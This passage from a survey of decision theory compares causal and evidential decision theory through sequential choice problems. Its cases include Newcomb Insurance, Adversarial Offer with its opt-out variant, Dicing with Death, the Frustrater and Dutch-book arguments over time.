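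| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Her only ratifiable plan now is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". If she tosses, the two forecasts are equally likely, so the plan is worth $75 and no other plan is worth more. But if she makes the choices one at a time and follows best-equilibrium CDT, she one-boxes, bets "right" and leaves with $125. She therefore does $50 better when she can't choose both acts at once.

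The extra control never hurts her if we hold the contents of the box fixed. When the box holds $100, tossing and betting "wrong" averages $125, the same as one-boxing and betting "right". When it is empty, tossing and betting "wrong" averages $25, while one-boxing and betting "right" loses $75. Agents with the control still get less on average, because having it is a sign of a worse box. An agent who chooses one act at a time can settle on one-boxing, and then the box is sure to hold $100, but an agent who chooses a whole plan can settle only on tossing, and then the box holds $100 half the time.

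Schwarz concludes that an agent who could bind her later choice at the first stage shouldn't do so. But CDT may lead her to bind herself anyway. Suppose she intends to one-box without binding herself. Then the box holds $100, and she could make $175 instead of $125 by binding herself to two-box and bet "wrong". So once binding is an option, staying unbound is no longer ratifiable. She ends up relying on the coin and expects $75. If she could act before the predictor studied her, she would pay up to $50 to lose the power to bind herself.

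### Four principles of dynamic consistency

Schwarz separates several principles that are easy to confuse. He assumes an ideally rational agent whose basic desires don't change and who learns nothing relevant about the world between her choices. A plan is *choosable* if she could rationally choose it from among whole plans. It is *implementable* if, at each point, she could rationally choose the act it specifies.

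He compares two versions of CDT. Under permissive CDT, an agent may choose any ratifiable option. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she may choose only a ratifiable option that is worth at least as much as any other, valuing each as if she were sure of choosing it.

| | Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC1 | A choosable plan is implementable | Holds outside unusual cases | Fails |
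| DC2 | If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each of its acts once the agent has done the earlier ones | Fails | Fails |
| DC3 | If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is choosable once the agent has done the earlier parts | Holds | Fails |
| DC4 | If a plan has the highest expected utility for an agent sure of following it, each of its acts does too when its turn comes | Holds outside unusual cases | Holds outside unusual cases |

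DC2 fails because a plan may look best only to someone who won't follow it. Two-boxing and betting "wrong" has the highest CDT value for an agent who expects to one-box. Once she has taken both boxes, she no longer expects that, and betting "wrong" looks bad. Schwarz doesn't think a causalist should want DC2.

The coin case is a counterexample to DC1 for best-equilibrium CDT, because tossing and then betting "wrong" is the only choosable plan, but the agent must one-box at the first stage. Permissive CDT avoids the counterexample because an agent who is sure she'll toss, and will then bet "wrong", expects $75 and has no reason to switch, so she may carry out the plan.

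DC3 is the most common formulation of dynamic consistency. The proof that it holds under permissive CDT is short:

1. Suppose a plan is choosable. Then, for an agent who is sure she'll follow it, no other plan has a higher CDT value.
2. Some of those other plans begin with the same acts and differ only later. So for this agent, no way of continuing after the shared acts is better than the plan's own.
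3. She was already sure that she would do the earlier acts. Doing them leaves her beliefs unchanged, so the comparison still holds when she reaches the later ones.

The proof assumes that if she had acted differently later on, her earlier acts would have been the same.

Schwarz gives a counterexample to best-equilibrium CDT in which an agent decides whether to press one button, and then whether to press another. She is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices.

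| | Forecast: first button only | Any other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, pressing both buttons is the only choosable plan. Pressing only the first isn't ratifiable, because someone sure of doing so would get $12 and could have had $15 by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes ratifiable. Stopping is worth $12, while pressing the second button as well is worth $10, so best-equilibrium CDT requires her to abandon the only plan that was choosable at the start. Schwarz is not much troubled by this, because he sees no reason why her attitude to a plan should stay the same while she imagines carrying it out, if carrying it out would be irrational anyway.

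DC4 is the principle Schwarz finds plausible, though he can prove it only with further assumptions. The main one is that the agent is always sure what she would later choose if she made a given choice now. An invented example shows why this matters. An agent can take $60 now or go on to choose between two doors, and a friendly predictor has put $100 behind whichever door she'd take. If she has no idea which door that is, each door has a CDT value of $50, so the plan of taking the $60 beats both plans that involve a door. But its first step is a mistake, because going on to the doors is worth about $100, since she can expect to pick the one with the money. Schwarz calls cases with this feature bizarre and leaves open what to say about them.

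Outside such cases, DC1 holds under permissive CDT. Under best-equilibrium CDT, it fails only where controlling all the acts at once would indicate that the agent has worse options, as in the coin case. The causalist can therefore explain the difference in winnings the same way she does in Newcomb's problem.

The restriction on new information excludes more cases than it seems to. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow described a paid exchange of boxes in which each plan that seems permissible at the start has a second step that CDT later forbids. Schwarz replied that when no plan is ratifiable, the agent can't foresee how her indecision will end. Learning which box she took therefore gives her new information, so the case falls outside his principles. He agreed that it was odd for this information to make such a difference.

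### Psycho Insurance

In Newcomb Insurance, the agent accepts less than she could have had. Ahmed's companion case, Psycho Insurance, adds a sure loss that she could avoid by doing nothing. She may press a button, which costs her $1 if the predictor predicted that she would press it and pays her $1 if he predicted that she wouldn't. She may then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

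| | Predictor forecast pressing | Predictor forecast not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

She trusts the predictor, so she knows that she'll take the bet. If p is her probability that he forecast pressing, not pressing is worth 0.5 − 2p dollars, while pressing loses 50 cents whatever the forecast was. So when p is above ½, she presses, bets, and loses 50 cents, which Ahmed calls a Dutch book spread over time. If she doesn't press but still bets, she follows a dominated plan, as Weirich notes, because pressing and refusing the bet pays 50 cents more whichever forecast he made.

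In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that not pressing is ratifiable too, and is worth 50 cents to someone sure that she won't press. Pressing is worth −50 cents, so under best-equilibrium CDT she doesn't press, whatever she believed at the start. Deliberation alone wouldn't protect her. If she starts at p = 0.7 and follows the gradual process that Armendt describes, she leans towards pressing, which raises p further until she is sure that she'll press.

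Schwarz suggests that even permissive CDT may not allow her to press. Suppose she is sure she will press, and so is almost sure that the predictor predicted it. If she refrained, she might still believe that he had predicted pressing. She would then know he was wrong, refuse the bet, and break even. Pressing would then not be stable.

But this defence would also make the good solution, not pressing, unstable. Suppose she is sure that she won't press and expects to win 50 cents. By the same reasoning, if she were to press, she would know that the forecast was wrong, refuse the bet and make $1. Similarly, in Newcomb Insurance, an agent sure of one-boxing would think that if she took both boxes, she would bet "wrong" and make $175. One-boxing, which was worth $125 to her, would then no longer be stable.

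## Two boxes sold by someone who predicts the buyer

In Psycho Insurance, the agent loses money over two choices, and a causalist can defend each choice separately. That defence doesn't work if a follower of CDT loses money on a single offer she was free to refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such an offer, which they call Adversarial Offer. Unlike the bets on the past and on entangled particles, it doesn't depend on the agent's views about determinism or physics.

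A seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. The buyer and seller both think his prediction is right with probability 0.75. She cares only about money, and for now she has no coin or other random device whose outcome he can't predict.

| | Seller forecast B1 | Seller forecast B2 | Seller forecast neither |
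|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she buys a box, it holds $3 only if the forecast was wrong, which has a 25% probability. She pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average and so loses an average of 25 cents. If she follows EDT, she keeps her dollar.

Under CDT, she uses the same probabilities for the forecast whichever act she considers. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that he forecast B1, B2 and neither. Then:

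CDT value of B1 = 3(p₂ + p₀) − 1

CDT value of B2 = 3(p₁ + p₀) − 1

The two values add up to 3(p₁ + p₂ + 2p₀) − 2. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this equals 3(1 + p₀) − 2, or 1 + 3p₀. The total is at least $1 because, as she knows, at least one box holds $3 and the pair costs $2. At least one of the boxes is therefore worth 50 cents or more to her after she has paid for it. Declining is worth nothing, so she buys a box whatever she believes about the forecast.

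Thinking longer doesn't help her. As she leans towards buying one box, the other looks better. If she leans towards declining, both boxes look better, because the seller has then probably filled both. Someone sure of declining would value each box at $1.25 or more, so not even declining is ratifiable. She could also have foreseen that, once she had paid, she would take her own choice as evidence and agree with the seller that her box is probably empty.

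A two-boxer can blame her loss on having had worse options than other people, but the buyer can't, because declining would have cost her nothing whatever the boxes held. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no decision theory can do best everywhere, since someone could always hand out prizes for following a different theory. But a person who misses such a prize hasn't paid any money to do so.

The scheme works even if the seller has no private information. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a third person could make the forecast, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. The seller then knows no more about their contents than the buyer does, but still makes 25 cents a sale.

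### How accurate the seller must be

A seller who filled one box at random would be right half the time. He needs to do only slightly better than that, as long as he adjusts the prize. Suppose he is right with probability ½ + e about a buyer who takes a box, and the prize is X dollars.

1. A box that she buys contains the prize with probability ½ − e, so he makes a profit if (½ − e)X is less than 1, which means that X is less than 2/(1 − 2e).
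2. At least one box contains the prize, so the CDT values of the two boxes add up to at least X − 2. If X is more than 2, at least one of them is worth buying.

Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) therefore works. The range is $2 to $4 at 75% accuracy and $2 to about $2.22 at 55%. With a prize of $2.10 and 55% accuracy, she expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, while he expects to make 5.5 cents from her.

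Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where a player also does well by making the move her opponent didn't expect. Most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program predicts a person's next move from earlier ones. By October 2020, it had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

That is enough of an edge to build a similar offer. Suppose the program's owner paid $1.50 to anyone who won a round and charged $1 to anyone who lost, with no payment for a tie. For every 100 rounds that people won, they would collect $150 and pay out $161. Yet whatever the program throws, one of a player's three throws beats it, one loses and one ties. So under CDT, the values of her three throws always add up to 50 cents, and at least one of them is worth about 17 cents or more. She keeps playing, though she could stop at any time.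 (The 61% is an average over many people, and an unusually erratic player might come out ahead.)

A causalist could still insist that nobody can predict a follower of CDT even this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that this would then have to be part of what following CDT means, so anyone who tried to follow CDT and was outguessed by the seller wouldn't really have been following it. They find this hard to accept for a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has. He can run the code and see what it does, however cleverly it reasons, so on that definition no such program could follow CDT. They think someone could in principle predict any agent who chooses deterministically in the same way, by copying it atom by atom.

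This reply seems right. CDT requires an agent to choose an option with the highest CDT value, but it doesn't require the agent to be hard to predict. A program can follow CDT while breaking ties in alphabetical order.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer has a coin whose tosses the seller can't predict. If she tosses it to choose between the boxes, she finds the $3 at least half the time and makes an average profit of at least 50 cents. Her CDT valuation is then an accurate forecast of her winnings, and the seller loses money.

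However, CDT never gives her a reason to prefer tossing the coin. Tossing is worth the average of the two boxes, so it can't be worth more than the better one. If the boxes tie, she may toss, but she may also take B1. If she always takes B1 in a tie, the seller can rely on it. He might also prevent a tie, for instance by always adding a cent to B1, although a buyer who keeps adjusting her beliefs as she deliberates could end up at a tie again.

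Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a scheme that works even on buyers who toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. Their simplest idea is for the seller to leave both boxes empty if he predicts that the buyer will randomise. He only has to predict that she'll toss a coin, not how it will land. But she may then decline to buy. Suppose she is sure that he didn't predict a refusal, and thinks he is as likely to have predicted B1 as B2. If she thinks the probability that he predicted a coin toss is above one-third, both boxes have a negative CDT value.

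A second variant avoids this problem. The seller fills the boxes as in the original offer, but he watches the buyer choose and removes the money if he sees her take out a coin. Tossing the coin now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so under CDT a random purchase is worth about −$1, and she prefers to decline, which is worth $0. If she doesn't toss a coin, the contents still depend on a forecast that she can't affect, so the original proof applies and she buys one of the boxes. She loses 25 cents on average, as she did without a coin.

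In a third variant the seller doesn't have to watch the buyer. He leaves both boxes empty if he predicts that she will toss a coin, but he raises the prize to make up for her suspicion that they are empty. If she thinks there's an even chance that he predicted a toss, she must think at least one box has a probability of ¼ or more of containing the prize. A $5 prize then makes that box worth at least 25 cents more to her than its price. She buys, and if she tosses a coin as he predicted, he keeps her dollar. But the higher prize makes his mistakes more expensive, so to profit from buyers who don't toss, he must now be right about them more than 80% of the time.

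These variants can seem like cheating because the seller punishes the buyer's way of choosing as well as the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that deciding to consult a coin is itself an action, and they see no reason it should be harder to detect or predict than the decision to take B1.

Neal objects that a ban on randomising may amount to a ban on CDT. The argument concerns a participant in Newcomb Insurance who chooses among whole plans and so can't settle on one. Neal imagines a display that shows the number of boxes she currently intends to take, a button that switches it, and a hidden timer that makes the current choice final at some moment in the last ten minutes. Whichever number she intends to take, the other looks better, so she keeps pressing the button, and her final choice depends on distractions like an uncomfortable chair or thoughts about dinner. She has randomised just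 by following CDT, without being told to, and Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could predict the result.

Neal suggests that the argument might also show Adversarial Offer to be unrealisable, but leaves this open. There are reasons to doubt that it does. People playing rock-paper-scissors have every incentive to be random, yet a program that knows only their earlier moves still beats them. A seller meeting a new customer would have no earlier moves to use, but he needs to be right only 55% of the time, and she would have to be almost perfectly unpredictable to prevent that.

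If the seller did simulate her, she might wonder whether she was the simulation. This thought leads a follower of CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't lead her to refuse here. Suppose she gives herself an even chance of being the simulation, cares only about the real buyer's money, and is sure that both of them will decline. If she is the real buyer, both boxes are full, and buying one would make her $2. If she is the simulation, buying one would change the forecast, but the real buyer would still decline and lose nothing. Buying therefore has an expected value of $1, compared with zero for declining.

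### A coin toss for sale

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to decide whether the man goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus. Death can predict whether the man will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the fee be f. The last row averages over the two results of the toss.

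| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 5 − f | 5 − f |

If he picks a city himself, he will almost certainly die, and with the toss he has an even chance of surviving. But the CDT values of the two cities add up to 10 whatever he believes, so one of them is worth at least 5. The toss is worth less than 5, so under CDT he never buys it. The proof for the boxes works the same way. In both cases the agent knows that one of two options is good, and must therefore value one of them at half of the total or more, despite probably picking the wrong one.

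Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), agree that the case is a counterexample and use it to motivate a different theory. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the calculation but defends CDT.

Lu first argues that the man may not need the merchant. As he deliberates, he approaches an even split between the cities, with no inclination to buy the toss. If he then picks a city in a way that nobody can foresee, he gets the benefit of the toss without paying the fee. He could also toss his own coin. In either case, CDT would be right to refuse the merchant's offer.

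Ahmed's case therefore works only if Death can predict how the man breaks the tie but not how the merchant's coin lands. Lu considers two ways Death might do this. Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour, but the man has never faced this choice before, so there is no relevant data, and meeting Death would upset his usual habits. Or Death might simulate the man's reasoning. Lu argues that the simulation would stop at the even split, because from then on the man has no reason to choose one city over the other.

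The point about data has some force against Death, who meets each person once, but less against a seller who can make his offer to thousands of people and improve his forecasts. The point about simulation is weaker. The man can't tell how he will break the tie, but someone else might be able to. If the tie-break is a process in his brain, a full simulation will include it, just as someone who runs a computer program will see which option it picks when two are equal.

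Lu also tries to explain away the intuition that the man should buy the toss, with two stories about a penalty kick. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first story, the goalkeeper reads her muscles and face as she kicks. She should use the gadget, and CDT agrees, because it prevents him from reading her. In the second, he makes up his mind as she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar her hand without helping her score. On this view, people want the man to buy the toss because they imagine his situation is like the first story, when it is like the second.

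This may be true of some people. But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time, and the others about once in a hundred. Someone who thinks that is a good reason to use it may simply disagree with CDT about the second story, rather than have mixed up the two.

A blog post also called *Dicing with death*, by a self-described friend of CDT, describes more precisely when the man does badly. It distinguishes four cases by what Death can predict. The table shows the average payoff, assuming a follower of CDT ends up evenly undecided between the cities.

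| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does worse only in the third case, the one Ahmed has in mind. The post argues that even there, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided, because if indecision is certain to end in death, going to either city looks better. Buying the toss isn't stable either, because a man who is sure he'll buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and would rather pick one and save the fee. This is easier to see if the fee is the loss of both his arms. No choice or state of indecision is then an equilibrium, so perhaps CDT gives no advice.

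That might be enough for a man whom Death will meet wherever he goes. It is less satisfying for the buyer of the boxes, who wants to know whether to spend her dollar. Lu ends by accepting that followers of CDT will fare badly against Death if the case is possible. Death leaves the man no good options, and rationality requires only that he choose as well as he can. But the buyer does have a good option, since she can keep all her money by not buying a box.

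### Cases outside the theory's scope

A causalist may grant that a seller could do all this and still deny that it matters, because CDT wasn't designed for people whose choices a seller can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this objection to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They don't think they can refute it, but they expect few decision theorists to like it. Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists use to show their theory's strengths. And if CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents, such as computer programs, we'd still want a theory that does.

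They also point out a practical difference between Adversarial Offer and Newcomb's problem. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might follow CDT anyway, because she thinks no one will ever offer her a million dollars on these terms. She can't dismiss Adversarial Offer as easily, because anyone who can predict her has a financial reason to make it.

### Similar cases by Armstrong and Spencer

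The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong independently devised a nearly identical game with repeated rounds. In each round, the player picks "zero" or "one", or leaves for good. If a predictor has forecast her pick correctly, she loses 1 and plays again. If not, she gains 3 and the game ends. However likely she thinks each forecast is, one of the two numbers has at least an even chance of differing from it, so playing another round has a CDT value of at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and she never leaves. Against a perfect predictor she loses forever, and knowing that she has lost every previous round doesn't change the calculation.

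Armstrong's predictor has to be more accurate than Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. If he is right 75% of the time, the player loses three rounds on average before she wins one, and the 3 she then gains cancels her losses. If he is right 90% of the time, she loses nine rounds on average before she wins one and ends up 6 down.

In Spencer's version, which he and Wells call The Frustrater, the agent pays nothing but passes up a sure gain. She may take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. A reliable predictor has put a total of $100 in the boxes. If he forecast that she would take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other, and if he forecast the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The CDT values of the boxes therefore add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. Under CDT she takes a box, which is probably empty. Solomon (2025) points out in *Risk-averse Causalists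 aren't so easily frustrated* that this argument assumes she is neutral about risk.

The Frustrater has the same structure as Adversarial Offer, with the envelope in place of the option to buy nothing. The loss is larger but easier to defend, because an agent who ends up with nothing is no poorer than when she arrived, whereas the buyer of an empty box in Adversarial Offer has paid a dollar.

Many causalists aren't moved by the case on its own, so Spencer adds a choice before it, in a case called Two Rooms. In Room 1 the agent gets $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. If she knows that she follows CDT, she expects to take a box in Room 2, and probably the wrong one. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the $100 is in A, a 40% chance that it is in B, and a 20% chance that each box has $50. If she also thinks she has only a 20% chance of picking the right box when the $100 is all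 in one, Room 2 is worth 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26 to her. She therefore chooses Room 1 and gets $35, although she could have had $40 by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope.

This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. Suppose an agent knows that a particular option in one decision would pay her some amount, and that every option in another decision would pay her one fixed, smaller amount. According to the principle, a rational agent always prefers to face the first decision. Spencer's reason is that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who will choose rationally among them, though they can for someone who expects to choose badly. The principle therefore applies only to ideally rational agents.

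Spencer excuses the losses in Ahmed's Insurance because the agent's earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that excuse doesn't apply in Two Rooms. If the agent thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value taking either box at $50, the envelope at $40 and Room 1 at $35. Both therefore prefer every option in Room 2 to Room 1, but she goes into Room 1 anyway. Spencer doesn't fault her for that, since $35 is better than an empty box. Spencer thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2, because a rational agent would never need to protect herself from her own later choices.

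## Sure losses from two offers in sequence

The buyer of the boxes loses 25 cents on average, but a quarter of the time she finds $3 and comes out ahead. A causalist who distrusts the critic's averages can therefore still dispute that the buyer has lost anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by adding another offer so that she is certain to lose money, even though the seller's forecasts are still right only 75% of the time.

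Offering to undo the purchase for a small fee does not produce a sure loss, because she knows about the refund in advance. Once she has paid for a box, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty, so she would gladly pay the fee to return it and recover her dollar. Working backwards, she sees that buying a box would only cost her the fee, so she doesn't buy one.

### Paying to avoid an offer

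Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra offer first, in a case they call Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. The seller makes his forecast on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday, on the same terms as before. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays him 20 cents. She knows all the rules. He doesn't try to forecast what she'll do on Monday, and she can't commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

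A follower of CDT reasons as follows:

1. On Tuesday, at least one box will have a CDT value of 50 cents or more, whatever she then believes about the forecast. So she'll buy a box.
2. On Monday she can't choose a box yet. Which box she'll take is just another uncertain fact, and it is correlated with the forecast. The box she takes will hold the $3 with a probability of 25%, so letting the offer go ahead is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.
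3. Paying is worth −$0.20, which is better, so she pays.

She loses 20 cents for certain, when she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Any fee below 25 cents would also lead to a sure loss. The seller would prefer her to refuse on Monday, because he'd then make an extra 5 cents on average.

| | Value on Monday | CDT value on Tuesday, while she is choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 cents | −$0.20 | No longer possible |
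| Refuse, then buy a box | −$0.25 | $0.50 or more for the better box |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 |

The same beliefs can produce both values of buying a box, even though the values look contradictory. Suppose she is sure that the seller forecast a purchase, and thinks he is as likely to have forecast B1 as B2. Each box then has a ½ probability of being full. But the box she ends up taking has only a ¼ probability of being full, because her choice tends to match the forecast. On Monday she uses ¼, since she is predicting how her purchase will turn out. On Tuesday she uses ½ for each box, since under CDT she mustn't treat her choice of a box as evidence about what's in it.

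Her reasoning on Monday seems faultless, given what she expects to do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday would pay too, if she knew that she'd follow CDT on Tuesday. They also imagine that the buyer's spouse, who shares her bank account and her beliefs, makes Monday's decision. The spouse would also pay the 20 cents, and no other choice seems sensible. The loss comes from the purchase that the buyer expects to make on Tuesday. Spencer similarly blames the loss in Two Rooms on the agent's disposition to take a box.

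### Whether Monday and Tuesday differ

A causalist may reply that choices made at different times needn't be consistent with each other, because the agent is in a different situation each time. Most decision theorists accept this about Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT would pay in advance to commit herself to taking one box but, without that commitment, later takes both. Evidentialists have little ground to object, since EDT leads to similar reversals in other cases.

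In Newcomb's problem, though, she loses her influence over the forecast between the two choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer find no such loss between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made his forecast on Sunday and she has no influence over the boxes on either day. Her valuation changes only because, under CDT, she treats the choice she is making now differently from her past and future choices. They add that defenders of this kind of inconsistency often argue that nobody can exploit it with a Dutch book, but here the seller can.

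The causalist could instead point out that on Tuesday the buyer gains control over which box she takes. Schwarz's defence of CDT in Newcomb Insurance relies on a similar idea. Gaining this control explains why her valuation changes. But the control includes the power to buy nothing, and it's strange for a rational person to pay to lose that control.

### Whether CDT permits the purchase

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that a rational agent will buy a box on Tuesday. He takes Oesterheld and Conitzer to be using orthodox CDT, in which the agent acts on the beliefs she had before deliberating. In the version he prefers, she may choose only a ratifiable option, and since she has none, she should stay undecided.

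If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average, so she shouldn't pay on Monday, and she does better than an evidentialist, who buys nothing. If he can, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, and if that's right, she has no reason to pay on Monday.

Schwarz can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option in such a case. The agent should then pay the 20 cents if she expects to buy a box. He finds this acceptable because she is protecting herself from her own inclination to do something stupid. CDT never permitted the purchase, so it hasn't permitted a series of choices that leads to a sure loss.

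This is a good answer to the charge that CDT recommends the whole sequence. It's less clear that a causalist is entitled to call the purchase stupid. Declining isn't ratifiable either, so the judgement that declining is better has to come from something other than the CDT formula. The problem also doesn't depend on using her initial beliefs, because at every stage of her deliberation at least one box looks worth buying.

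### Doubts about Dutch books over time

Another defence is to accept the loss but deny that it shows irrationality. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the inference from sure losses to irrational beliefs or preferences, for Dutch books and money pumps alike. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books, and CDT is a form of expected utility maximisation. They think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but reject them when they count against CDT. A causalist can avoid this charge by accepting expected utility for other reasons, or by trusting only Dutch books in which all the bets take place at one time.

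The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives some support for treating bets over time differently. A well-known example, due to Lewis, concerns people who plan to change their beliefs in the wrong way. According to the usual rule, *conditionalisation*, when you learn E, your new probability for A should be your old probability for A given E. Suppose someone gives E a probability of ½, and A a probability of 80% given E, but plans to lower A to 60% if she learns E. A bookie can sell her three tickets that seem fair to her:

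- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true;
- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if E is false;
- for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if E is true.

She spends 90 cents. If E is false, she collects 80 cents. If E is true, she collects 20 cents, and the bookie then pays her 60 cents for a ticket that pays him $1 if A is true, which cancels her own $1 ticket. Either way, she loses 10 cents.

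The bookie exploits the gap between what a bet is worth to the agent now and what she expects it to be worth to her later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much someone can lose this way. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two valuations give to any event. If the agent's liability is limited, the bookie can be sure of taking at most D/(1 + D) of her initial wealth, so a gap of 20 percentage points could cost her a sixth of it. The paper notes that such a loss shows that the valuations are inconsistent with each other, but not that either is inaccurate.

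It can be reasonable to expect such a gap. In an example by David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that, in an hour, will make him believe he can fly. With some invented prices, he would now sell for one cent a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly, then buy it back in an hour for 90 cents, for a sure loss of 89 cents. But it would be absurd for him to become more confident that he can fly just because he will believe it later.

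Philosophers have looked for a test that separates cases like this from real irrationality. Christopher Hitchcock suggests asking whether the bookie needs to know something that the agent doesn't. The box seller needs no such knowledge if a third person fills the boxes, but a bookie who exploits the man with the drug doesn't need any either. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, in which an agent merely suspects herself of incoherence. Anna Mahtani objects that Briggs's test counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to separate the two kinds of case.

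On Monday, the buyer resembles the man with the drug, because she expects to misjudge the value of something later and takes precautions. But by Tuesday she won't have taken a drug or forgotten anything, and she'll still want the same things. She distrusts her later self only because that self will be following CDT. If this is a case of self-doubt, her choice on Monday is reasonable, but the objection to her choice on Tuesday remains. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that we should be careful about drawing conclusions from sequences of choices, but they point out that someone who ignores sequences still has to deal with the original offer of two boxes.

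Another Dutch book against CDT involves memory loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability of heads when she wakes should be ½ or ⅓.

Hitchcock describes a scheme against people who answer ½. Suppose, with invented stakes, that Beauty bets $15 on tails on Sunday and $10 on heads each time she wakes, all at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall either way. The scheme works if she follows CDT, because each time she wakes, she considers only the bet she is being offered. An evidentialist would take her acceptance as a sign that she accepts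 the bet at the other waking too.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds a scheme, for a generalised version of the problem, against followers of CDT who answer ⅓. Together, the two schemes cover both answers. According to the paper, the fault lies with CDT, which lets outcomes that the agent knows are impossible affect her decision. The same thing goes wrong for Suzie in Betting on the Past. However, the bookie in Hitchcock's scheme makes the extra bet only when Beauty is sure to lose it, so some philosophers think the loss comes partly from how the experiment works, not just from Beauty's beliefs.

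### A bet on one's own act

The opt-out case depends on a particular pair of boxes. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a bookie can exploit any gap between an act's CDT value and its EDT value, as long as the agent might do the act.

The original version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses Death in Damascus. The man is evenly undecided between the cities. As part of his choice, he can pay 1 unit of utility for a ticket that pays 3 if he survives. Under CDT, he has an even chance of surviving, so he values the ticket at 1.5 and buys it. Just after he chooses, the bookie offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He is now sure that he'll die, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether or not he survives.

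He knows about the bookie's second offer from the start, but this doesn't protect him as knowing about the refund protected the buyer. He will receive and accept the offer whether or not he has the ticket. While he is choosing a city, he values the promise alone at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and the promise with the ticket at −0.5, so he buys the ticket.

A commenter doubted that this would work in general. Suppose an agent never takes the right-hand path unless a cosmic ray has disrupted her brain. Taking that path is then terrible news, although it causes only a little harm. To exploit this difference, the bookie has to get her to take the path. But if he pays her enough to take it, she has an ordinary reason to do so, and her choice is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski responded by reversing the order, so that the bookie sells a bet before the decision and buys it back during it.

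The revised argument uses this order. Let C be the CDT value of an act and V its EDT value, and suppose that C is higher. (If V is higher, the bookie reverses the payments.)

1. Before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a ticket. If she does the act, the ticket pays her C minus whatever the act yields, and she pays him if the result is negative. If she does something else, the ticket pays nothing.
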